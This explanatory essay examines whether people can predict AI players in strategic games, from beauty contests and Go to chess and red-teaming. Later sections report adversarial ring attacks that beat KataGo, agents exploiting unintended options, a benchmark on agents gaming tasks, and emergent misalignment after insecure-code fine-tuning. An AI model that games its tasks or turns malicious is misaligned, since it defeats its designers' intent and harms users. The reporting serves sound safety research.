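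In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, Esponda and Vespa (2014) had subjects vote alongside computers whose rules the subjects knew. Between 50% and 80% of subjects voted wrongly, depending on the feedback they got. Subjects did better when they saw the computers' votes before voting.

In the example, a voter who sees one red vote and one blue vote only has to notice that a computer never votes blue when the ball is red. A voter who doesn't see the votes must notice this too, but must first realize that a split is the only case worth considering. Esponda and Vespa attribute most of the errors to the difficulty of learning from a hypothetical event. An earlier version of the paper, Esponda and Vespa (2012), *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, reports that people kept making the mistake despite experience and hints about when a vote matters.

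Other experiments have had similar results. Moser made the consequences of winning an auction less hypothetical and found that mistakes in hypothetical thinking explain a substantial part of the winner's curse. Aina, Amelio and Bruett found that people revise their beliefs differently when they consider possible evidence in advance, although the timing should make no difference.

### Errors of calculation or errors of prediction?

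The winner's curse results are largely evidence about arithmetic, not about how well people predict others. Subjects who bid on a deck of cards had no seller to misjudge, and Esponda and Vespa's subjects knew how the computers would vote. Charness and Levin also found that subjects who answered more probability questions correctly made better bids.

Misjudging other people may still add to the error. Bids were higher in earlier studies of the company problem than in the card version, though those studies also differed in other ways. Koch and Penczynski separated the two difficulties in an auction and found that both the beliefs people form about opponents and the conclusions they draw from winning contribute to the error.

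The objection is much weaker for the vote on the tax. Those students' stated forecasts of what others would do were far off, and different information about others produced different votes. Even so, Dal Bó and colleagues suspect that the forecasts were wrong because students had trouble thinking through what would happen in each game. Some students apparently failed to foresee how their own behavior would change, which fits this explanation because predicting their own behavior hardly required them to know what someone else was thinking.

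The distinction matters most when choosing a remedy. Telling a buyer that the owner is rational would not help, because the buyer already knows exactly when the owner will sell. Before making an offer, the buyer needs to work out what a sale would imply about the value of what they're buying. Someone who can't do this would probably also mispredict an optimizer in the buyer's position, expecting it to offer something like 60 when it would offer nothing.

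## What do people expect of AI players, and are they right?

People tend to expect AI players to be more rational than other people. This was badly wrong for two chatbots from early 2024 but is closer to the truth for later ones. The computer players in earlier experiments followed rules that a researcher had written. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from large amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Nobody writes its strategy for a guessing game, so people have to forecast its choice by using its reputation, drawing on experience with similar programs, or trying it out.

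### Students against two chatbots

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play three-player beauty contests for a prize of £3. The target was two thirds of the average of the three guesses. The students first played several versions against each other and later played once against ChatGPT and Claude. They learned no results until the end.

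| | Against two students | Against two chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Average guess | 29 | 23 |
| Share who chose 0 | 4.2% | 15.3% |
| Average guess, leaving out zeros | 30.5 | 27.2 |

Half of the students guessed lower against the chatbots, by 18 points on average. But well over a third guessed higher, by about 7 points, so the students did not share one view of how a chatbot plays.

The games against people always came first, so some students may have understood the contest better by the time they played the chatbots. In one of the four sessions, the three-player contest against people was the first task. Without that session, the difference between the average guesses shrinks from 6 points to about 4 and is no longer statistically significant. The increase in guesses of zero is a little more robust, with 3 of the remaining 54 students choosing zero against people and 9 against chatbots.

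Barak and Costa-Gomes asked the students to explain their guesses. Of the 11 who chose 0 against the chatbots, six thought the chatbots could reason their way to the equilibrium of 0, for example because the chatbots had come across similar problems. Four expected the chatbots to cooperate, since three players who all choose 0 share the prize. This is an odd reason, because the prize is fixed at £3 and the players would split it just as evenly if they all chose any other number.

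Both chatbots, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, had chosen 50. Claude 2 calculated that the target could not be much above 67, then chose 50 as a compromise between too high and too low. GPT-3.5 also recommended the middle of the range, and called this approach the "centipede game", which is the name of a different game. A guess of 50 survives one round of elimination, but it is also the average guess of a level-0 player.

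The wrong forecast did not hurt these students' chances of winning, because any guess below 50 beats two chatbots that both guess 50. If the student guesses *x*, the target is 2(100 + *x*)/9. The student misses it by |7*x* − 200|/9 and each chatbot by (250 − 2*x*)/9, which is larger whenever *x* is below 50. Even a guess of 0 wins, because the target is then 22.2, which is 22.2 points from the student and 27.8 from the chatbots. A guess of 28.6, almost the same as the students' average guess against each other, hits the target exactly.

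A student who expected both chatbots to guess 0 was therefore wrong by 50 points about each, but still won £3. The student was lucky that the group had only three players. Against three chatbots guessing 50, a guess of 0 would only have tied, and against four or more it would have lost.

Most of the students could pick a winning number when they knew the other players' numbers. In a separate task that showed them the numbers of eight computer players, 59 of the 72 did so. When they played against the chatbots, they had to predict the numbers themselves.

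### How later models play guessing games

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, put 16 published versions of the beauty contest to five models from 2024 and 2025, 50 times each. The prompts described the people in the original experiment as the opponents. The table compares the models' average guesses with the target that the original players' guesses imply, for four contests with 18 players. (It ignores the small effect of the model's own guess.)

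| Opponents and fraction | Target | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students, one half | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Nagel's students, two thirds | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year students, two thirds | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference, two thirds | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

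The models nearly always guessed lower than the people had. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, a summary of the research, concludes that models often lose by playing "too smart". The table only partly supports this. All five models guessed too low against Nagel's students in the two-thirds contest, but four of the five guessed too high against the first-year students. Only Llama 4 Maverick was too low every time. It is also unclear whether the models were forecasting their opponents or imitating them, because the prompts described the model as a member of the same group with the same skills.

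An optimizer should be easiest to forecast in the two-player contest, where 0 is weakly dominant, but someone who treated the models as rational optimizers would have done worst in this game. The description of the opponent should have made no difference, yet the models' average guesses ranged from 19 to 26 against first-year students and from 1 to 20 against people at academic conferences. Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the 500 explanations that came with these guesses, and it classified none as identifying 0 as the dominant choice.

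Small changes in wording also changed the models' guesses. When the researchers replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average guess in the two-thirds contest with Nagel's students rose from 22 to 34. When they presented the same contest as a television challenge in which players put stones in a pot, Llama 4 Maverick's average fell from 3 to 0. Such changes would not affect a rational player who understood both versions.

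Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the two-thirds contest. The prompts described the opponents as humans, other AI models, or AI models "like you". The guesses of 21 models clearly depended on the opponent, with a median of 20 against humans and 0 against AI models. Twelve of these models, including o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, typically guessed exactly 0 against AI models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 lowered their guesses, but usually not to 0. GPT-3.5 guessed 50 regardless of the opponent.

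Kim interprets the lower guesses against AI models as a sign of self-awareness, but they can be explained more simply if the models had just learned the idea that AI systems reason further than people do. Guessing 20 against humans is sensible, because it hits the target if they average about 30. Guessing 0 against AI models is less sensible, because a rough calculation from Kim's figures puts the target at about 5 or 6 for a contest with one copy of each of the 28 models. The models that guessed 0 made the same mistake as the 11 students, though a much smaller one.

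### Games where the best choice depends on the opponent

In rock-paper-scissors, the results changed quickly from one generation of models to the next. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) tested GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 against two simple bots. One bot repeated its move after a win and, after a loss, switched to the move that beats the one it had just played. The other repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move that loses to the one it had just played. The table shows average wins minus losses.

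| | First bot | Second bot |
|---|---|---|
| People | +2.0 | +6.4 |
| Language models | +4.5 | −6.4 |

An optimizer that detected the pattern would have beaten both bots. DeepSeek-R1, a model designed to reason at length before answering, had the worst result against the second bot, with 20 more losses than wins.

Newer models did better. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 411 people in games of 300 rounds against 15 bots. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against the bots with fixed patterns, mainly because they found the patterns sooner, though people caught up later in the game. The smaller GPT-OSS 120B got worse as the game went on. Neither people nor models could exploit the most complex of the fixed-pattern bots.

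Wang and colleagues also compared methods for predicting each player's next move. The equilibrium forecast, which gives each option a probability of one third, was the least accurate for both people and models. The models could still be rational, since an optimizer has no reason to randomize against a predictable opponent.

Short computer programs that the researchers fitted to the record of play made more accurate forecasts. The program that best described people predicted the models poorly, and vice versa. The simplest accurate program for people tracks how often the opponent makes each move, while the one for Gemini 2.5 tracks which move tends to follow which. These programs are only candidate explanations of the play, but they suggest that asking "what would I do next?" is a bad way to forecast a language model's choices.

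*Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) reports tournaments of the game Colonel Blotto in which people stayed ahead of AI models. Each player divides 100 campaign trips among nine states and wins every state where they make more trips than the opponent. Any fixed division loses to some other division, so success depends on guessing how the others will divide their trips. In the last of three tournaments, 207 human strategies and 207 strategies from 26 models all played each other, and people took all top ten places.

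The models' published scores also varied widely. People won an average of about 238 of their 413 matches and the models about 175, but the four strongest models did better than the average person: Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294 wins, Grok 4 291, GPT-5 277 and o3 268. The weaker models often stayed close to an equal split of 11 trips per state. A forecaster could learn this tendency from a sample of their strategies but could not have derived it from the rules.

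People hardly changed their strategies when models joined the Colonel Blotto tournament, even when half of the opponents were models. In the beauty contest, students who expected their opponents to be more rational could choose numbers closer to 0. Colonel Blotto has no such number to move toward, so players can't work out how to respond just from expecting a very rational opponent.

Another difficulty is that the models may not act to maximize points. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) collects 15 comparisons of language models with people, and the models were more generous or cooperative in most of the bargaining and cooperation games. For example, in a 2023 study by Brookins and DeBacker, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37% for people. So the students who expected chatbots to cooperate were partly right, though not about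 the game they were playing. We can't tell from the choice alone whether GPT-3.5 missed that defecting was dominant or behaved as if it had a goal other than points.

Teo proposes that language models play the textbook solution of any well-known game because the solution appears in the text they learned from. The evidence above fits this badly, since the prisoner's dilemma is as well known as any game and the solution of the two-player beauty contest had been in print since 2008. The trend, however, is toward the textbook solution. In a 2024 study that Teo lists, Kitadai and colleagues found that models with more reasoning ability came closer to the theoretical solution of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other can only accept or reject it.

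### Predicting where a model will succeed

A model can play like an optimizer only where it can find the best choice, so a forecaster also needs to know where it will succeed. People judge this mainly by generalizing from a few examples. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected almost 19,000 such judgments. Each respondent estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and then revised the estimate.

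For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimate of whether it would get the other right. When people did change their estimate, they seemed to react more to wrong answers than to right ones. They often expected a model's knowledge to follow the same patterns as a person's. For example, respondents who saw a model keep track of the players in a story about a soccer match grew more confident that it would get a similar question with almost the same wording right, but Llama 2 70B answered the first correctly and the second incorrectly.

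A more capable model can do worse than a simpler one when people choose what to use it for. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models. The first can do only arithmetic, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. People who see the second model solve a hard problem may trust it with all of mathematics, and will then get more wrong answers than from the first model, which they use only for arithmetic.

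To test real models, Vafa and colleagues scored people's confidence *b* that a model would answer correctly. The score was *b* when the model was right and α(1 − *b*) when it was wrong, scaled so that perfect forecasts earned 1. A larger α puts more weight on the model's errors, so an α of 1 suits someone who would use the model when they are more than 50% sure of it, and an α of 99 suits someone who needs to be 99% sure. Out of eight models, GPT-4 had the highest score (0.57) when α was 1 and the lowest (0.379) when α was 99. The second result is weaker evidence than the ranking suggests, because the highest score at that level was only 0.392 and the values of *b* came from a statistical model of the survey answers. Still, GPT-4 was by far the most capable of the eight, and this did not make it easier to forecast when α was 99.

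Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, identified one source of these errors, which is that people expect AI to struggle with the same problems humans do. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly and people 67%, but the problems that were hard for people were no harder than others for ChatGPT. Other participants, who were paid for accuracy, then forecast the results. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, forecasts fell by about 6.5 points for a person and about 3.2 points for ChatGPT, although the ChatGPT forecasts should have barely changed.

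Experience did not fully correct the mistake. In another experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people were right 78% of the time on easy ones and 23% on hard ones, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15% when the experimenters presented it as a black box.

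People can also become too pessimistic. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents and expectant parents mistakes by a parenting-advice chatbot. All the mistakes were equally useless, but some were ones a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the question was which one to buy. Others were stranger, such as recommending baby food. Most of the chatbot's answers are very useful, but 39% of the parents who saw the strange mistakes chose to receive a link to it, compared with 49% of the others.

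### Does it help to ask the model?

Language models can explain their answers, which might make them easier to forecast than other opponents. Researchers test this by checking whether someone who has read the explanation predicts the model better. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two forms of the test. In forward simulation, the predictor sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's answer. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor also sees the answer and predicts how it would change if the input were slightly different. Counterfactual simulation is closer to forecasting a player in a new game.

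The results so far are discouraging. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used counterfactual simulation to study unusual behavior and mistakes by two Qwen models, one small and one large. The models' ordinary explanations did not improve predictions. Training the models to explain themselves better helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the new explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. The predictors were five other language models, so people might react differently, but a false explanation seems unlikely to help them.

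Asking a model how well it will do has a similar problem. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate. The test covered only models that answer without reasoning first, since a model that reasons could have solved the task before giving its estimate.

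### Is "treat it as a rational optimizer" a good rule?

The rule is appealing because it seems to make an unfamiliar opponent predictable. Alekseenko and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment in which 72% of participants felt better able to predict a game theorist than a granny. The rule works for language models in some games, but only with extra information.

In a beauty contest, a forecaster also has to consider what the model is likely to assume about its opponents. For most of the 2025 models that Kim tested, the forecast is then a guess of about 20 against people and close to 0 against other AI models, and both are roughly right. Someone who simply predicts the equilibrium will be right only when the opponents are other AI models. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, the rule correctly implies that strong models will exploit a predictable opponent, but it doesn't predict how quickly.

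In a prisoner's dilemma or a bargaining game, the rule is unreliable unless the forecaster knows the model's goal, and assuming that points are its only goal has often been wrong. The rule can also fail when one option is dominant, as in the two-player beauty contest, at least for models like GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. In Colonel Blotto, the rule gives no usable forecast unless the forecaster has a good idea of what the model predicts the other strategies will be.

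The answer also depends on how recent the model is. GPT-3.5 guessed 50 against AI opponents, while GPT-5, released less than three years later, guessed 0. The newest models in these comparisons are from late 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. If the trend has continued, the rule should work better for current models than for those tested, especially in short games with a known solution.

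With a language model, however, a forecaster often doesn't need a rule, because they can try the game on the model first. Some *Spektrum* readers did this with their friends, and a language model is much easier to sample. Anyone who had asked GPT-3.5 the Edinburgh researchers' question a few times would probably have seen the number 50. The trial has to use the same model and nearly the same wording, since replacing a few words with synonyms moved GPT-4o mini's average by 11 points.

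## Can people predict a player more capable than themselves?

People can't predict every move of a player who is better than they are, at least not unaided and in time to use the prediction. If they could, they would play just as well by making the predicted moves. But they can often predict who will win, and in some positions they can predict the better player's mistakes.

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell turned him down with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, later developed the idea into a general argument about prediction. The article *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this argument with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

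### What the argument rules out

If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every chess position, you could play as well as it does by making the move you predicted on each of your turns. Since you don't play that well, you can't predict its move in every position.

This reasoning is valid, but it only rules out perfect prediction. Suppose a forecaster has a 90% chance of predicting each of a program's moves, independently of the others. The chance of predicting every move in a 40-move game is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. If one wrong move is enough to lose to a strong opponent, a forecaster who played the predicted moves could still lose nearly every game.

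The argument also depends on people acting on their predictions, and they often don't. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's subjects showed deeper strategic thinking in their forecasts than in their own choices, so a person can predict somewhat better than they play.

People can fail to predict a player who is no better than they are. In rock-paper-scissors, two people who choose at random are equally good, and neither can predict the other. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that an AI less competent than people overall might still be hard to predict because it considers strategies they have trouble thinking about.

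### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its exact moves, but they knew that it was designed to win and was good at it. As a player becomes more capable, we become less sure of its exact moves but more sure of the result, which is called *Vingean uncertainty*.

The article imagines a player called RandomBlue to show that predicting a player's moves is separate from predicting who will win. On each turn, you assign a probability to every move Deep Blue could make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both players, but you would expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move probably has a strength you missed, whereas the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

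In the race to 100 with steps of 1 to 10, a novice might give each possible step a 10% chance. A perfect player who moves first will win every game, while a player who chose each step at random would land on all nine key totals about once in a billion games. The novice would make the same move-by-move forecasts for both players, but could predict the winner just by knowing which one is perfect.

A novice can predict that a perfect player will win without predicting its moves, but only because the novice can't work through all the consequences of each move. Someone with unlimited time to calculate would know the winning moves too.

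Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends the idea to agents that build other agents or modify themselves. An agent that approves a more capable successor has to judge its design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

### When a forecaster can catch up

In a game small enough to solve, nobody can play better than a person who knows the solution. *Vingean uncertainty* makes an exception for such games because people may already know the best play. A beginner may still be unable to predict an optimizer in a race game, but a lesson or a few rounds of practice can teach them how.

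People can also limit what a stronger opponent can achieve without predicting its moves. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups by surrounding them. Solving a life-and-death problem means working out whether a particular group can survive. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes proofs in the form of solution trees, which give a successful answer to every reply the opponent could make. A player with a complete tree showing that the group can survive can keep it alive however capable the opponent is.

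The study analyzes 83 solved Go problems on the full-sized board. They can be solved because stones outside a certain area don't affect whether the group of stones in question survives, so the game tree can leave out most of the board. Chess endings with few pieces have also been solved completely, but a whole game of Go has far too many possible positions to solve, about 10^172.

For most positions in large games, the "best move" is a strong program's judgment. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents game their tasks, checked twenty Go positions with repeated computer searches, but notes that this does not prove there is only one winning way to play.

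People can better predict a more capable player if they have extra time and computing power. Anyone who has a copy of a program and can run it under the same conditions can predict it closely, however much better it plays. Recognizing a good move is easier than finding it, so the fact that people see a move's strength in hindsight doesn't mean they could have predicted it. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised the commentators and its opponent, the champion Lee Sedol, with the 37th move of their second game, which people later recognized as exceptionally strong.

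### How often grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, could learn some of its ideas.

The researchers first looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't. They compared AlphaZero's chosen line of play with worse lines it had searched, and looked for patterns in its internal activity that separated the two. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped an earlier version of AlphaZero choose the final version's moves in new positions, and if it fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

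Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four of these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
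| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Even after studying, they missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves.

One puzzle shows why the moves were hard to find. A grandmaster placed a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal to tempt the opponent to push a pawn, planning to return it to the grandmaster's square afterward. The pawn push would expose the opponent's king, making it worthwhile for AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen a few moves later. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the grandmaster called the move "clever".

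These figures probably understate how well grandmasters would predict AlphaZero in an ordinary game. Schut and colleagues chose difficult positions, in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, and many positions in a normal game are much easier. They also asked the grandmasters for the best move, not for a forecast of AlphaZero's move. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, reports that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but chose a different one. In some of those cases, they might have forecast AlphaZero's move correctly if asked.

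A player who picks the same move as AlphaZero doesn't always understand the plan behind it. In one early puzzle, a grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move but missed some of the finer points of the plan.

It is less certain that the grandmasters learned these particular ideas. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but they used few puzzles and had no comparison group that studied something else. They acknowledge that the training may simply have encouraged the players to look for unusual moves, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

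*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it was not trained on human games. This overlap gives a strong human player some basis for predicting AlphaZero's moves.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, people have learned to predict a superhuman program well enough to beat it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an adversary, to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

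The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions before each move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions, which can take more than an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

Yet the adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo then fails to protect. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

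A forecaster who knew only how strong KataGo was would have picked the wrong winner, because strength against ordinary opponents predicts results only against opponents who play in roughly ordinary ways. KataGo was better than people in nearly all positions, but it was not a rational optimizer, since a perfect player would have protected the ring of stones.

The adversary relied on a forecast of KataGo's moves. While searching for a move, it estimated KataGo's replies with KataGo's own network, but without the search that KataGo normally adds. The researchers also tried simulating KataGo exactly, which brought no further improvement in the tests they could feasibly run, where KataGo examined up to 128 positions per move. The accuracy of the forecast mattered more for an earlier trick, which got KataGo to end the game too soon. When KataGo examined eight positions per move, the adversary using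 that trick won 88% of games with the exact simulation and 15% with the rough one.

People could also use the ring strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from records of the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used ring attacks against several other leading programs.

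The expert only had to predict one kind of mistake and steer the game toward positions where KataGo would make it. He couldn't have predicted its move in most positions. People also needed a program to find the weakness. Players had been practicing with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it could win again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses: the developer's method, nine alternating rounds of training an attacker and a defender, and a different type of neural network. New adversaries beat all three. The table shows how often various adversaries won.

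| Defending program | Positions examined per move | Type of attack | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | Ring | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift of two stones | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 56% |
| Program trained for nine rounds | 512 | Ring | 81% |

Ring attacks differ in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People find these differences subtle and defend against all the variants about equally well. The programs learned to stop the variants they had trained against, but not to defend against ring attacks in general. Their weakness is therefore easier to predict than any particular move they will make. After 2022, a person could have predicted that the next version of KataGo would also lose to some kind of ring attack, and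 would have been right each time Tseng and colleagues checked.

### Strategies that designers did not foresee

People can also fail to predict a program they built, even though they chose its goal. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker and colleagues trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with movable boxes, walls and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place. The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents propel themselves while standing on a box, and the researchers had not expected the agents to exploit that.

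Lehman and colleagues (2020) collected many older examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In one, students wrote programs to play a form of tic-tac-toe on a board of unlimited size. One program, evolved by repeatedly selecting the most successful variants, won by playing on extremely distant squares. Its opponents crashed because representing such a large board used up their memory.

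In more recent Go research, one of the adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained learned to make KataGo give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needed to capture a stone in return, but couldn't, because a rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. The researchers found this strange, since KataGo had trained under that rule and receives information about which moves the rule forbids.

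In each case, the designers could have predicted that training would raise the score, but not how. They could also have been wrong about the result they cared about. The tic-tac-toe program won its games, as the score required, but the students had presumably wanted a program that played well. A forecast of the outcome is reliable only for the goal the program is pursuing, and training can reward something slightly different from what the designers intended.

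The forecaster also has to know what options the program has. Yudkowsky (2015) gives the example of a novice who can't imagine everything a chess program might do in a game but knows that it won't knock over the board. The novice can be sure of this because the program can only choose chess moves. AI agents often have more options. In *CheatBench*, an agent that has to win a chess or Go game can also reset the game, open files and send requests to other software. The task doesn't explicitly forbid getting help from a chess or Go engine. For the Go games, *CheatBench* therefore keeps the engine and the winning moves outside the files the agent can see.

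### Playing an opponent you can't model

Someone who can't predict a capable opponent can prepare for the worst case or act on a best guess. We can compare these approaches using Halevy and colleagues' two-game experiment. The table shows what each of the participant's options paid, in Canadian dollars, against each of the opponent's options.

| Participant's option | Predictable game: A | B | C | Harder game: A | B | C | D |
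|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 12 | 11 | 0 | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| b | 5 | 13 | 0 | 4 | 14 | 0 | 6 |
| c | 12 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 11 | 12 |
| d | – | – | – | 13 | 8 | 6 | 0 |

In the predictable game, a participant who trusts the opponent to take the dominant option, A, can choose c and count on $12.

In the harder game, each of the opponent's four options is the best response to something the participant might do, so a rational opponent could choose any of them. A participant who reasons step by step can narrow these to B and C. An opponent who looks only at their own payoffs would choose C, which has both the highest single payoff and the highest average. Opponents who think further ahead choose B or C. Against B and C, the participant's option a pays $12 or $13, and option b pays $14 if the opponent chooses B. A participant who reasons this way should expect more than $12 from the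 harder game and so prefer it, whatever their attitude to risk.

A participant who prepares for the worst would prefer the predictable game, because every option in the harder game can pay nothing. Even choosing at random among the four options in the best proportions guarantees an average of only about $7.50.

The main analysis covered only participants who had chosen c in the predictable game. In 55% of cases, they valued that game at least as highly as the harder one. The share was the same across all participants, according to Halevy and colleagues' supplement.

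Fear of a careless opponent can't easily explain this preference. Against an opponent who chooses at random, option a averages $9 in the harder game, while no option averages more than $7.67 in the predictable one. Players who doubted their opponent's competence should therefore have preferred the harder game.

The preference doesn't show that people were preparing for the worst case. A participant who planned to choose a in the harder game and mostly expected C would prefer the predictable game if they thought the chance of A was even slightly above one in thirteen. Choices in the harder game don't answer the question either. About 71% of them were a, which fits step-by-step reasoning but also has the highest average payoff. Some participants clearly found the reasoning difficult. One quoted in Halevy and colleagues' 2021 draft writes that "my head is hurting from this back-and-forth thinking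 ad infinitum."

The draft reports that participants who ranked the predictable game at least as high as the alternative against both an undergraduate and a doctoral student in economics favored it less strongly against the doctoral student. Halevy and colleagues had expected people to favor it more strongly against the more sophisticated opponent. A doctoral student is much closer to the participants' own level than AlphaZero is to a grandmaster's, so the result may not carry over to a far more capable opponent.

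Whether caution is sensible depends on the game and the opponent. In a constant-sum game, a player who chooses the best guaranteed result loses nothing against an optimizer that foresees their strategy, because they could not have done better. Against a fallible opponent, the same choice can mean missing a better result. Caution can also sacrifice a lot in other games. In Halevy and colleagues' harder game, a participant who correctly expected C could earn $13, compared with a guaranteed average of about $7.50. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, some students who chose seemingly cautious options against computers gave up money they could have earned by predicting the computers correctly.

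Preparing for the worst case doesn't help a player choose when every option loses in that case. The Go expert faced this situation against KataGo. He would almost certainly have lost by playing normally, so he risked very little by betting that KataGo had a specific weakness.

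## What do the experiments imply for human red-teaming?

The researchers who beat KataGo were red-teaming it, which means deliberately looking for ways a system can fail or do harm, before others find them. AI companies, government institutes and outside researchers do the same with language models. The experiments suggest that people will find such failures more easily by trying things than by predicting what will happen, and several cases from 2025 and 2026 fit that.

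A red-teamer first decides which harms to look for, such as a model deceiving its user or breaking into a computer. They then set up a situation where one of these harms could occur, run the model, read the transcript of what it did, and judge whether it would do the same in other situations.

A tester can run the model and read the transcript without forecasting what the model will do. If a failure occurs in a share *f* of runs, a tester who makes *n* runs will see it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If the failure occurs in 6% of runs, 50 runs give about a 95% chance of seeing it. If it occurs in one run in 4,000, the same chance requires about 12,000 runs, which a program can easily do but a person would find tedious.

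But *f* depends on the situation. If the failure never occurs in the situations a tester sets up, no number of runs will reveal it. Testers therefore need one forecast to choose which situations to try, and another of what the model will do in situations nobody has tried.

### A result that researchers did not expect

A survey from early 2025 comes close to testing such forecasts. Jan Betley and colleagues had given GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without warning the user. The retrained model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When the researchers asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it often picked tyrants. They called the effect emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behavior had produced many others.

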